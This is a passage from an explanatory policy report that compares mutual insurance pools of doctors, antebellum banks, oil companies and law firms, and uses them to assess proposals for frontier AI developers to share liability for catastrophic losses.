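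Doctor-owned insurers have also campaigned to limit what patients can recover. In 1975 California capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation. In a paper in an Alaska Legislature bill file, a critic calculated that inflation had reduced the cap's real value to about $91,000. In 2014 a ballot measure would have raised the cap to about $1.1 million and required random drug tests for hospital doctors. Doctor-owned insurers were among the largest donors to the campaign against it, which raised nearly $60 million, and voters rejected the measure. In 2022 the two sides agreed to raise the cap gradually.

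The insurers argue for caps on jury awards for pain because these awards are unpredictable and high premiums drive doctors out of risky specialties. The argument has some merit, as Ohio's doctors found when most of their insurers left. But a cap saves an insurer money without preventing any injuries, and it most hurts people with severe injuries and no lost wages to claim, such as children. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after several states adopted caps, although other studies have found little effect on the quality of care. Campaigning is part of what these companies sell. In *Why It's Vital to Choose a Doctor-Owned Medical Malpractice Insurer*, White, the president of one such company, The Doctors Company, lists it among the benefits of membership.

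Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986 so that doctors could not escape a bad record by moving to another state. Insurers must report malpractice payments to it, and hospitals and licensing boards can look doctors up, but patients cannot. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* explains that a payment must be reported only if it settles a written complaint and is made on behalf of an individual. This gives a doctor's lawyer a reason to have the hospital named in the settlement instead of the doctor.

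Like INPO, doctors defend confidentiality by arguing that openness discourages honest reporting. State laws generally keep hospitals' reviews of their own doctors out of court for this reason. But a record of payments, like an INPO rating, contains no admissions of error, so publishing it would not discourage people from making them.

Colorado's doctor-owned insurer, COPIC, has shown that a mutual can encourage some openness. Since 2000 it has helped doctors tell patients promptly about bad outcomes and has paid some of the patients' expenses without asking them to give up the right to sue. The programme excludes deaths and cases where the patient has made a written demand. Patients learn more than they used to, but the payments do not appear in the data bank.

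Insurers have been most willing to share information that identifies nobody. The Doctors Company recently gave researchers its heart-related claims from 2010 to 2024, with names removed, for *Analysis of Closed Claims in Cardiovascular Medicine*. As in anesthesia, other doctors can learn from the mistakes without knowing who made them, but patients can't use the files to find out which surgeons to avoid.

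## Pools with few members: banks, oil companies and large law firms

P&I clubs have hundreds of members and doctors' mutuals have thousands, so one member's accident costs each of the others very little. A pool of frontier AI developers might have only five members. Few well-documented pools have been close to that small, but one of them, a group of Indiana banks that began with ten members in 1834, had an excellent record. Oil companies and large law firms have formed bigger pools whose members are large businesses. These cases suggest that a small pool helps only if members owe a lot for one another's failures and have the power to step in before they happen.

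### Indiana's banks and New York's Safety Fund

Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own paper money, which they promised to exchange for coin. When a bank failed, its notes could become worthless and the towns that used them could run short of money. Six states set up schemes to insure their banks' debts. The FDIC (2024), the federal agency that now insures bank deposits, concludes that the states cared more about keeping money in circulation than about protecting individual depositors and noteholders.

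New York created the first scheme, the Safety Fund, in 1829. Its promoter, Joshua Forman, took the idea from the Hong merchants of Canton, whom the Chinese government allowed to trade with foreigners and made liable for one another's debts. New York's version was much milder. Each bank paid half a percent of its capital into the fund every year until it had paid 3 percent, and payments resumed at the same rate if failures drained the fund. A bank with $160,000 of capital therefore never owed more than $800 in a year, however many other banks failed. The banks also had little control over one another. Until 1837 they chose two of the three commissioners who inspected them, but then the governor took over all the appointments.

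About ninety banks belonged to the fund at its height. Eleven of them failed within three years, and by 1842 the fund's solvency was in doubt, according to the FDIC. The state's bank examiner blamed every failure on reckless banking. The first to fail, the City Bank of Buffalo, had made large loans to its own president. The failures cost the fund roughly $2.5 million, while 3 percent of the members' capital came to only about $1 million. New York issued bonds to pay the creditors, which the surviving banks slowly repaid through their yearly contributions. From 1842 the fund insured only notes, so depositors lost their protection.

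Indiana was stricter than New York. Its State Bank consisted of ten "branches", but each had its own shareholders and kept its own profits, so they were really separate banks. They had no shared fund, and if one failed, the others had to pay all its debts, however large. Each branch started with $160,000 of capital. If one failed owing $300,000 more than it had, the other nine would each pay about $33,000, a fifth of that capital, while a New York bank of the same size would have paid its usual $800.

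The branches could also act before it came to that. Each sent a director to a central board, and the legislature chose the board's president and a few more directors. The board could examine a branch's books, limit its lending and dividends, or close it. The system had about twenty branches by the late 1850s, and none failed in roughly thirty years.

Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that these insurance schemes controlled moral hazard to the extent that member banks had both the incentive and the power to restrain one another's risk-taking. Incentives were weakest in New York and strongest in Indiana. The theory fits these two states well, but other differences between them could also explain the result.

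Indiana's state government initially owned half of the State Bank's shares and protected it from most competition until the 1850s, so its branches had secure profits and less reason to take big risks. The branches were in different towns, so a branch that reported a neighbour's bad loans to the board was not doing so to win the neighbour's customers. In New York, an 1838 law let people open banks outside the Safety Fund, and members could move to the new system when their charters expired. Sound banks had good reason to move, because the fund was charging them for other banks' failures.

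A comparison within Indiana avoids some of these problems. From 1852 the state also let almost anyone open a "free bank", which backed its notes with government bonds and did not guarantee other banks' debts. Most of the free banks closed within about ten years, while the State Bank's branches survived. But many of the free banks that closed paid their noteholders in full. Many free banks were also small ventures that existed mainly to issue notes, so they were probably riskier than the branches from the start, regardless of the guarantee.

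Across all the states with insurance schemes, the results were less encouraging than in Indiana. Weber (2010), an earlier version of the same paper, found that the schemes protected creditors well but did not prevent panics, and that banks in them failed somewhat more often than other banks. The schemes that spread losses most fully among their members controlled moral hazard best. More recent statistical work links long coverage by mutual insurance to more risk-taking, and double liability to less. Double liability made a failed bank's shareholders pay in up to as much again as they had invested. On this evidence, making owners pay for their own bank's failure may work better than making other banks pay.

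Calomiris and Jaremski note that all six schemes had disappeared by the 1860s. Indiana's ended because a federal tax on state banks' notes pushed most banks into a new national system, not because of its losses.

### How oil companies share losses without inspecting one another

Oil Insurance Limited (OIL) is a mutual in Bermuda that insures energy companies' property and some of their liability for pollution. Sixteen companies formed it in December 1971, when commercial insurers were cutting back cover for property damage, runaway wells and pollution, according to the *Oil Taxation Manual* of HMRC, the British tax authority. It began business in 1972. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine (2019) reports that in 2019 OIL had more than fifty members, insured over $3 trillion of assets and paid up to $400 million for one member's loss.

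The most detailed public description of OIL is *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013), which the insurance broker Marsh prepared with OIL's help. According to the guide, OIL sets premiums by a formula designed to recover past losses rather than predict future ones. A member's share depends on how much property it owns, adjusted for its type of business and amount of cover. OIL fixes each member's share of a year's losses and collects the money in equal instalments over the next five years.

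Suppose an explosion at one member's refinery does $310 million of damage. Under the 2013 terms, that member pays the first $10 million and OIL pays the other $300 million, which was then its limit. All members together fund 60 percent of OIL's payment, or $180 million. A member with a 4 percent share pays $7.2 million of this, or $1.44 million a year for five years.

A company had three options for the other $120 million. It could join a second pool whose members shared this part of their losses too, decline this part of the cover from the beginning, or agree to repay OIL $24 million a year for five years. A company that chose to repay would bear $130 million of its own $310 million loss, as well as its share of the common bill, and OIL would be partly its insurer and partly its lender.

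OIL checks who joins. In 2013 an applicant needed at least $1 billion of assets, a sound credit rating or acceptable security, an acceptable ten-year loss record, and a history of high standards in health, safety and environmental protection. OIL could end the cover of a member that stopped paying or no longer met the eligibility rules.

After that, there was little monitoring. OIL did not require engineering inspections, and Marsh lists this among the advantages of joining. Two refiners with the same assets and the same cover paid the same share, even if one maintained its equipment much better. Marsh says, though, that membership gives companies a forum for sharing information about the industry. In 2013 the members were due to vote on bringing back experience rating, which would have compared each company's losses over five years with the average.

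### What the hurricanes did to the oil pool

Hurricanes tested the arrangement in 2004 and 2005. OIL lost $1.2 billion in 2004, and Insurance Journal reported that its members were contractually required to repay it between 2005 and 2009. In 2005, Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the oil platforms and refineries of the Gulf of Mexico, and losses that year came to $2.8 billion.

The members' promises to pay were valuable, but OIL had to pay claims before it could collect the premiums. The ratings agency S&P treated this delay as a risk and based its rating partly on the members' financial strength, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Affirms OIL's 'A-' Rating, Off CreditWatch; Outlook Stable* (2005). A pool that bills its members after a disaster is only as reliable as those members, which matters more when there are few of them and one disaster could weaken several at once.

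OIL responded mainly by limiting the losses its members would share. It cut the most it would pay all members combined for a single event from $1 billion to $500 million, and later raised it to $750 million (PropertyCasualty360, *Oil Insurance Ltd Aggregation Limits Increased*, 2007). By 2013 it paid only 60 percent of a company's losses from an Atlantic storm, up to $150 million. All members shared the first $300 million of such losses each year, and companies with property in the storms' path paid the rest.

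Nine dissatisfied members had already left at the start of 2007, taking about 12 percent of OIL's risk-adjusted insured assets, according to Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1*. Utilities had more reason to leave than most. Very few of them benefited from the jump in energy prices after Katrina and Rita, unlike the great majority of OIL's members, according to i-law. A utility in a region without hurricanes was also paying for damage to oil platforms that it could do nothing to prevent.

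A departing member had to pay at once what it would have owed over the next five years for losses that had already happened. Insurance Insider's *OIL leak costs ex-members $200mn* reports a total bill of $200 million for the nine departing members. The charge serves the same purpose as a P&I club's release call.

OIL has lasted for more than fifty years, which shows that large companies can share losses for a long time with little policing. But oil companies have strong reasons, independent of the mutual, to prevent accidents, so OIL's record is weaker support for a pool of AI developers than it first appears. OIL mostly insures companies against damage to their own property. A company whose refinery explodes also loses income while the refinery is closed, which OIL does not cover, and has to pay for any damage above OIL's limit. BP, which largely insured itself, spent more than $60 billion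 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, around 200 times the most that OIL would pay in 2013 for one member's loss.

Most members also buy further cover from commercial insurers, which often send engineers to inspect refineries and platforms, and governments inspect these sites too. OIL probably benefits from these inspections without paying for them. Its worst losses came from hurricanes, which inspection cannot prevent, although it can reveal a badly secured platform. Nobody appears to have compared the accident records of OIL's members with those of similar companies outside it, so the effect of OIL's light approach on safety is unknown.

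### What law firms tell an insurer that their rivals own

Large law firms are a better test of whether competitors will disclose sensitive information. They compete for the same clients and hire away one another's partners, and a firm's mistakes usually harm someone other than the firm. Baker and Swedloff interviewed dozens of people at law firms and insurers to find out why so many firms still insure one another. Their paper, *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017), reports that nearly half of the country's 200 largest firms belonged to mutuals, although commercial insurers would have covered them with fewer demands.

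The mutuals require their members to provide capital and some of their partners' time. Members must also disclose how they are governed, what they own and owe, how they manage risk, what malpractice claims they face, and what they plan to do next. A competitor would find most of this useful. A rival could learn from a firm's balance sheet which partners might be ready to leave, and perhaps from its strategic plan where it intends to open an office.

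The best known of these mutuals is the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS). Thirty-five firms with 5,000 lawyers founded it in 1979 with $1 million of capital, according to ALAS's *Our Story*. It now insures 224 firms with about 85,000 lawyers, including 95 of the 200 largest firms, and offers up to $100 million of cover for a single claim (ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* (2026)). If all 224 firms split a $100 million claim equally, with no reinsurance, each would pay about $450,000, or roughly $1,200 per lawyer at a firm of average size. This is a small sum for a large law firm, but the amount per lawyer is much more than the $100 that a large claim might cost a doctor in a mutual with thousands of members.

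ALAS's own staff examine each applicant's past claims and risk management. This helps explain how rivals can take part, because a firm can give its documents to the insurer's employees without sharing them with every other member. The separation is incomplete, however, because lawyers from member firms sit on the board that oversees those employees. ALAS (2026) reports that a partner at Dykema succeeded a partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon as chair in June 2026.

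After admitting a firm, ALAS relies heavily on giving it advice. Its lawyers advise members through publications and conferences, and review proposed mergers and lawyers a member wants to hire from elsewhere. They warn about conflicts of interest and unsuitable clients. They also have what ALAS calls the industry's most extensive database of malpractice claims against law firms, so a member can learn from other firms' mistakes.

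Giving this kind of advice is different from auditing whether a firm follows its own rules. A thorough audit would be difficult because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and cannot open every file to an outsider. The insurer can examine a firm's system for detecting conflicts of interest, but may have trouble checking how well partners use it on a particular case.

Between 98 and 100 percent of ALAS's members have renewed each year for 22 years, so at its current size no more than four or five firms would leave in a year. ALAS does not say how many of the firms that left had merged, found a better price or been pressured to go. High renewal suggests that members value the insurance and do not find the disclosure too painful. It also suggests that ALAS rarely drops a firm, either because it chooses its members well or because it is reluctant to punish them.

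Baker and Swedloff found that mutuals help with adverse selection and moral hazard, but also that many lawyers prefer them because they believe a mutual protects their professional independence from control by liability and commercial insurers. A member may accept close questioning from fellow lawyers partly because it keeps outsiders from exerting that control.

Some of what ALAS offers reduces the pressure on members to be careful. It advertises cover for punitive damages (which courts impose to punish serious misconduct), even in places that forbid or restrict such insurance. It pays for lawyers' defence in disciplinary proceedings. It also says that it supports the profession by "creating favorable law in the appellate courts", and that it has won all twenty of the malpractice cases it has taken through trial or arbitration since 2022. ALAS can choose to settle the cases it might lose,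 so this record is weak evidence of how often its members are negligent. Wrongly accused lawyers need a good defence, but ALAS, which advises firms on how to avoid mistakes, also helps to limit what they owe when they make them.

The evidence on safety is also limited. ALAS's basic rates have fallen by 13 percent since 2018, while it says commercial insurers' prices have risen. Fewer mistakes could explain the fall, but so could careful selection of firms, good investment returns or successful lawyers. As with ships, only a comparison with similar firms outside the mutual could separate these causes.

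### Whether smaller groups police themselves better

The table compares the four pools. The shares assume that members are of equal size and that there is no reinsurance.

| | Members | Each member's share of a loss | Rivalry | Power to inspect and restrain | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's banks | 10, later about 20 | About 5–11 percent, with no cap | Low | Strong | No failures in about 30 years |
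| New York's Safety Fund | About 90 | About 1 percent, with a yearly cap | Higher | Mostly held by the state | 11 failures in three years |
| OIL | 55 in 2013 | About 2 percent | High between oil companies, low between utilities | Admission checks, no required inspections | Has survived; effect on safety unknown |
| ALAS | 224 | Under 0.5 percent | High | Admission checks and advice | Very few departures; effect on malpractice unknown |

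The smallest pool has the best record, but it also had the highest liability, the strongest powers and the least competition. Two other states help to separate these causes. Ohio adopted a mutual guarantee in 1845 and added a fund to reimburse the banks that paid. It had around forty branches at its peak, and a board controlled by the banks could restrain them. A few branches failed, but the others paid the failed branches' debts. Vermont copied New York's capped fund in 1831 for a group that never had many more than a dozen banks, and the fund eventually ran short of money. Ohio's fairly large group, with strong rules, therefore did better than Vermont's small group with weak ones. Two states can't settle the matter, but they count against the idea that having few members is enough to make them monitor one another.

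NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual, fits the same pattern, since its few large members also had to accept inspections by a separate body. A large group can organise some monitoring too. ALAS has kept up its checks and advice while growing from 35 firms to 224, presumably because it pays permanent staff to do this work.

A small pool can also depend too heavily on one member. OIL requires a member with more than 30 percent of any pool to post security in advance, because the others would be in trouble if it could not pay. A share that large is unusual with fifty members, but in a pool of five where one company is twice the size of each of the others, that company would have a third of the total. If that company caused a disaster, the pool might lose its biggest contributor just when it needed the money.

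Large shares can also make members reluctant to expose a failing member. While a bank's problems are small, the others gain by making it stop whatever is causing them. Once its debts exceed its assets, closing it forces them to pay immediately, so they may prefer to keep it open and hope it recovers. During the panic of 1857, Ohio's board had sound branches lend to weak ones. The loans probably saved banks that were only short of cash, but they could also have hidden an insolvent one, and people who held its notes could not easily have told the difference.

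## Proposals for AI developers to share catastrophic losses

Frontier AI developers can buy only a small fraction of the insurance they might need to cover a catastrophe. Several writers have therefore proposed that developers, or the wider AI industry, share the cost of one another's disasters. Most of these proposals need a law to make companies take part. They would give companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but not always the power to influence it. Nobody appears to have set up such a scheme yet.

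### The insurance that developers cannot buy

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they never considered when they set the price. The industry calls this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers now carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

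Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI altogether. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to do so in their standard liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own, so the count overstates how much cover customers have lost.

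Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' retreat from covering AI threatens its spread. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to object, and said it would advise clients to use other insurers if one imposed AI exclusions.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but the companies that develop it cannot buy enough cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The chief executive of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it does not exist.

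OpenAI had arranged about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the figure. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a captive insurer, according to a Greek account of the same report, Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. Anthropic was already using its own money for part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The settlement, which concerned copyright rather than a catastrophe, was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

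Before its planned share offering in 2026, Anthropic warned investors that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and even of the whole insurance industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to err towards pessimism. But Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon raised a similar concern. He told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of businesses to claim at once.

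A fault in a widely used AI model is a serious problem for insurers because they rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one fault could affect a large share of an insurer's customers.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while the same amount of insurance against cyberattacks would usually cost no more than $1.5 million. Trout expects that no ordinary insurer would sell cover much above $500 million.

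### Four ways to divide the bill

Trout (2025) proposes requiring a few developers to insure against catastrophes and encouraging them to form a mutual that provides the cover. Trout and colleagues (2026) place a developers' mutual within a larger structure that also includes ordinary insurers and the government. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make all developers liable for whatever one of them could not pay. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, would create a separate pool for each of several sectors, such as health care, and include companies that use AI as well as those that supply it.

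| | Who joins | What it covers | Who decides | What compels membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more | A mutual owned by the developers or, failing that, a pool of insurers | A law that requires cover and bars pure captives |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developers | Catastrophes, with the government paying for the largest | The members, through a group captive | Left open |
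| Friedman | All frontier developers | Damages that the responsible developer cannot pay | Courts decide who is liable, and a formula divides the bill | A law that makes developers liable for one another |
| Afroze | Suppliers and users of AI in one sector | Harm from AI systems, without proof of fault | Elected boards and professional managers | A law that applies above a certain size |

### A compulsory policy for a few developers

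Trout's policy would cover only a short list of catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or disruption caused by large numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The insurer would also need a strong financial rating. It would pay only when a developer was legally liable, so Trout wants the law to assign liability for these disasters more clearly and strictly than it does now.

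Trout bars pure captives because they would let the largest companies satisfy the law without outside scrutiny. Google and Microsoft already own captives, and a captive has little reason to challenge its parent. Because it has no other customers, even a cut in its financial rating may matter little. Trout also thinks captives would harm smaller developers. If the largest companies insured themselves, too few others would remain to support a specialised insurer, and the law would still forbid them to operate without cover. For similar reasons, he would not let a company meet the requirement simply by showing that it had enough money.

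The case for a policy with the $2 billion minimum limit that Trout suggests depends on whether an insurer would notice dangers that a developer overlooked or chose to ignore, and make the developer fix them, more than on raising money for victims. By October 2025 OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors. A company with that much money could pay a $2 billion claim itself, but would still be unable to pay for a $500 billion disaster. Insurance at this level therefore does little about the judgment-proof problem, and could make it slightly worse because the developer would no longer bear the first $2 billion in full.

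Trout thinks it would, because an insurer is less prone to overconfidence than its customers and less caught up in their race. This argument is more convincing for an insurer with outside owners than for a mutual, whose board members would come from the companies in the race. Trout hopes the mutual would benefit from their expertise, and suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators lend staff to INPO.

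The law would pressure developers to form a mutual without requiring it. If they did not, the government could create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which regulators make ordinary insurers share a risk they do not want. Trout expects this pool to charge developers much more than a mutual would, since it would not return surpluses to them. He also expects it to spend less on preventing accidents, but still considers it an excellent second choice.

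The threat is plausible, since many American states created such pools for doctors during the malpractice crisis of the 1970s. But those pools mostly covered individual doctors for fairly modest sums. Ordinary insurers would lobby hard against having to cover losses from a biological weapon, and developers might reasonably expect the insurers to succeed. If so, the threat would do little to make rivals cooperate.

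Only one insurer would probably emerge, because there are so few customers. It could recover the cost of safety research without losing customers to a competitor. It would also have great power over each developer, since a developer that could not get insurance would have to stop any work for which the law required it. A mutual would give some of that power to the developer's competitors, which would create an obvious opportunity for collusion.

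### Why a wider and cheaper requirement might achieve little

A legislature might prefer a requirement that looked fairer and cost less, such as $100 million of general AI liability insurance for every developer and every large business that uses AI. Trout thinks this would do little, if anything, to make people safer. Several insurers would probably compete to offer it. They would keep prices low to win customers and collect data, and learn the risks from claims as they came in. That approach is sensible for wrong answers from chatbots, which happen all the time, but bad for catastrophes.

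Insurers would also exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. If the law required them to cover catastrophes, that cover would be a small part of a policy with a low limit, and nobody would build an organisation dedicated to preventing them. One insider told Trout that at worst the work would go to somebody who was already too busy. The insurer would divide its attention among thousands of customers, and the largest developers would use their captive insurers, which they own themselves.

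This argument leaves out that the broader requirement would help ensure that somebody could compensate victims of harms that are not catastrophes. Most of the people AI has harmed so far are in this group, including families who say that a chatbot encouraged a suicide and businesses that lost customers because of false statements. Trout, however, is mainly interested in preventing harm. A legislature could adopt both requirements, but it should not expect the cheaper one to achieve what the other would.

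### The mutual as one layer among several

A mutual of five or ten companies could not pay for the worst disasters alone. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues sketched a "coverage tower" in which ordinary insurers would cover some of the first losses, a developers' mutual would cover more, investors in catastrophe bonds could cover a little, and the government would pay above that. The arrangement resembles the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues think private insurance could just about cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but they do not say how large each layer should be.

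Trout and colleagues suggest that the government should cover the largest losses in return for security requirements, transparency rules, and payments from the developers. They also propose that the government share summary results from its classified tests of AI models, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because no private insurer could run these tests. The American programme that supports terrorism insurance is a warning against providing such support without charging upfront. It charges insurers nothing in advance, and there is some evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

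Proponents of a mutual for AI developers claim that mutuals have the best historical record of providing both effective private governance and lasting financial protection, and cite NEIL, the nuclear operators' insurer, as an example. The history supports the claim about financial protection better than the one about governance. Even NEIL left most peer inspection to INPO, which was backed by a strong regulator. The proposal for AI includes an insurer like NEIL but does not specify who would do the work of INPO and the regulator.

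Even a large insurance tower would cover only part of the damage to the economy. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Much of the rest came from frightened consumers and from insurers that suddenly withdrew cover. Courts rarely make a wrongdoer pay for a general slump, as many businesses found after the Baltimore bridge collapse. Members of an AI mutual would therefore have reason to prevent the harm courts would make them pay for, which might be much less than the harm they could cause.

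A disaster could also weaken all the members at the same time. Trout and colleagues worry that an AI catastrophe might cause investors to abandon the whole industry. The other developers would then face a large bill just as they lost access to new funding. OIL had a milder version of this problem when hurricanes hit many members at once, but most oil companies could still expect people to keep buying oil.

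The proposal comes from people with varied interests. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market and could gain from laws or standards that increase demand for AI insurance. His employer probably had less influence on his 2025 article, since he completed that research before he joined, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026). His co-authors on the July report include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI as well as employees of large insurers. According to a note in the report, the co-authors do not necessarily endorse all its claims and their employers do not necessarily endorse the report, so the researchers' participation is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic wants to join a mutual.

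### Making developers pay for a bankrupt rival

Friedman, who published his proposal as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the judgment-proof problem. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, his proposal would require the other developers to pay the rest. He models this on state insurance guaranty associations, through which a state's other insurers pay the customers of one that has failed.

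Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer worth $40 billion causes $100 billion of harm. It pays $40 billion and goes bankrupt, and under Friedman's plan the other developers owe the remaining $60 billion. A rival with a 30 percent share would owe $18 billion, nine times Trout's entire minimum policy. Friedman's plan therefore gives developers a much larger stake in one another's conduct than Trout's does.

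Friedman's plan also avoids most of the moral hazard that usually comes with sharing losses. Once a company has lost everything, it has no stake in who bears the remaining losses. The plan would shift those losses from victims, who bear them under present law, to the company's rivals, so the company's own reasons for taking care would hardly change.

Friedman is unsure, though, whether the others should start paying only after a bankruptcy. Bankruptcy could shut down a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let less scrupulous competitors buy its technology and hire its staff. He considers other triggers, including a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, and a decision by a government agency. Each would bring back some moral hazard, because the company would survive while others paid part of its bill. He suggests reducing this by treating the payments as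 loans or denying the company government grants.

An agency with the power to save a developer would face strong pressure to use it. Almost any frontier developer could argue that it was close to a breakthrough or that its collapse would help China. If companies expected the agency to agree, they would have less to fear from a disaster. Bankruptcy is a harsh trigger, but everyone knows in advance what it means.

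The other developers would divide the bill according to how risky each one was. Friedman suggests estimating this risk with a formula based on the computing power a developer uses, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. He hopes developers would become safer to reduce their shares. But these figures measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety staff and tested its models for an extra six months would owe the same share unless the delay reduced its revenue. The formula gives companies a reason to be smaller rather than more careful. A better formula would have to measure how careful each developer is, and companies would argue about every measure.

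### Why rivals might become watchdogs

Most developers now have little to gain from making a competitor safer. Friedman thinks his plan would change this, and gives the example of tools for alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its designers intend. A developer that invents a good alignment tool cannot easily make money from it, because rivals can copy it once it is public. If the developer had to pay for its rivals' disasters, it could reduce its expected bill by giving them the tool. This is probably the most persuasive part of the proposal, because sharing a tool does not require anyone to inspect or punish anyone else.

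Developers might also agree on common safety practices and outside audits. They might form mutuals to insure themselves against their new liability, with better cover for companies that met higher standards. Friedman cites the mutuals of large American law firms as evidence that fierce competitors can cooperate this way. The law would not specify any of these steps. In a shorter version of the argument for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he argues that this freedom is an advantage because developers know more than regulators and can act faster.

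Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard would help. If developers thought a rival had become more reckless because others would pay, they would watch it more closely. This may be true if they can see what the rival is doing and can stop it. Otherwise, the moral hazard would only increase the amount they expect to pay.

The experience of pre-Civil War banks suggests that the power to stop a member from taking reckless risks matters at least as much as how much the other members would owe for its losses. Indiana's banks were liable for one another's losses, and their joint board could close a failing member. Friedman's plan would make developers liable for one another's accidents but leave them to negotiate the power to stop one another. The most reckless developer would have the least reason to sign an agreement granting that power, and if it refused, its rivals would still have to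 pay for its accidents.

Friedman's arrangement could not expel a bad member and stop covering its losses, as a mutual can, because its purpose is to protect victims whatever the company has done. It therefore lacks the strongest penalty that shipowners' clubs and doctors' insurers had. A legislature could make up for this by letting a majority of developers demand an inspection, or by giving a regulator the power to act on developers' complaints. Friedman's plan is compatible with such additions, and he describes it as something to combine with other rules.

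The plan also applies only if a court first finds a developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, so it depends on unsettled law. And some disasters would bankrupt the whole industry. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If all the developers together could not cover a loss that large, most of it would still fall on the public.

### Pools that include the companies using AI

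Afroze focuses more on the harm that AI agents do in ordinary businesses than on frontier developers. An AI system might reject good job applicants because of their race, or a trading program might empty a customer's account. It can be hard to say whether the fault lies with the company that built the system, the one that supplied the data, or the one that used it. She proposes separate pools for finance, employment and health care, with both suppliers and users as members.

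Membership would be compulsory for companies above a certain size, to prevent adverse selection. She suggests thresholds such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year for an employer and 100,000 credit applications a year for a supplier. Contributions would depend on how many people a company's systems affected and on its safety practices, such as regular checks for bias.

An injured person would claim directly from the pool without having to prove fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the rules. This arrangement is a large improvement on the P&I clubs that Afroze takes as her model, and it would have no equivalent of their pay-first rule.

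Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. The pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurance would cover the rest. If an employment pool had 1,000 equal members, a $50 million claim would cost each of them $50,000. That is more than a doctor pays for a colleague's mistake, but a bank or a retailer would hardly investigate how another company hires people over that amount. The pool's professional managers would do nearly all the monitoring, as they do in shipping.

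Elected representatives of the members would oversee these managers. Including both suppliers and users on the board could help, because their interests differ. For example, hospitals would benefit if the pool made a software company test its products properly, and the company would benefit if the pool made hospitals train their staff. Neither group could relax the rules for itself without the other noticing. A mutual of frontier developers would lack this check because all its members would be suppliers.

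Afroze credits the P&I clubs with substantial improvements in ship safety, but the evidence for this is weak. She would let a pool suspend the cover of a member that performed badly, but it is unclear whether that member could keep using its AI system. If it could, its victims would have no pool to claim from. If the law made it stop, the pool would give its members the power to close part of a competitor's business.

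Frontier developers would belong to one of these pools only if they supplied systems to its sector. Losses caused by a model that helped terrorists or attacked a power grid would not fit into finance, employment or health care. Afroze's pools could therefore exist alongside a developers' mutual but would not replace one.

### Insuring a risk that nobody can price

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, made the most direct objection to these plans in a 2025 paper. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which customers have good security, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect the problem to be worse with AI. An insurer could see how large a developer was and which industries used its products, but would find it much harder to tell whether its models were safer than another developer's. If the insurer charged both the same, its prices would not reward the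 more careful developer.

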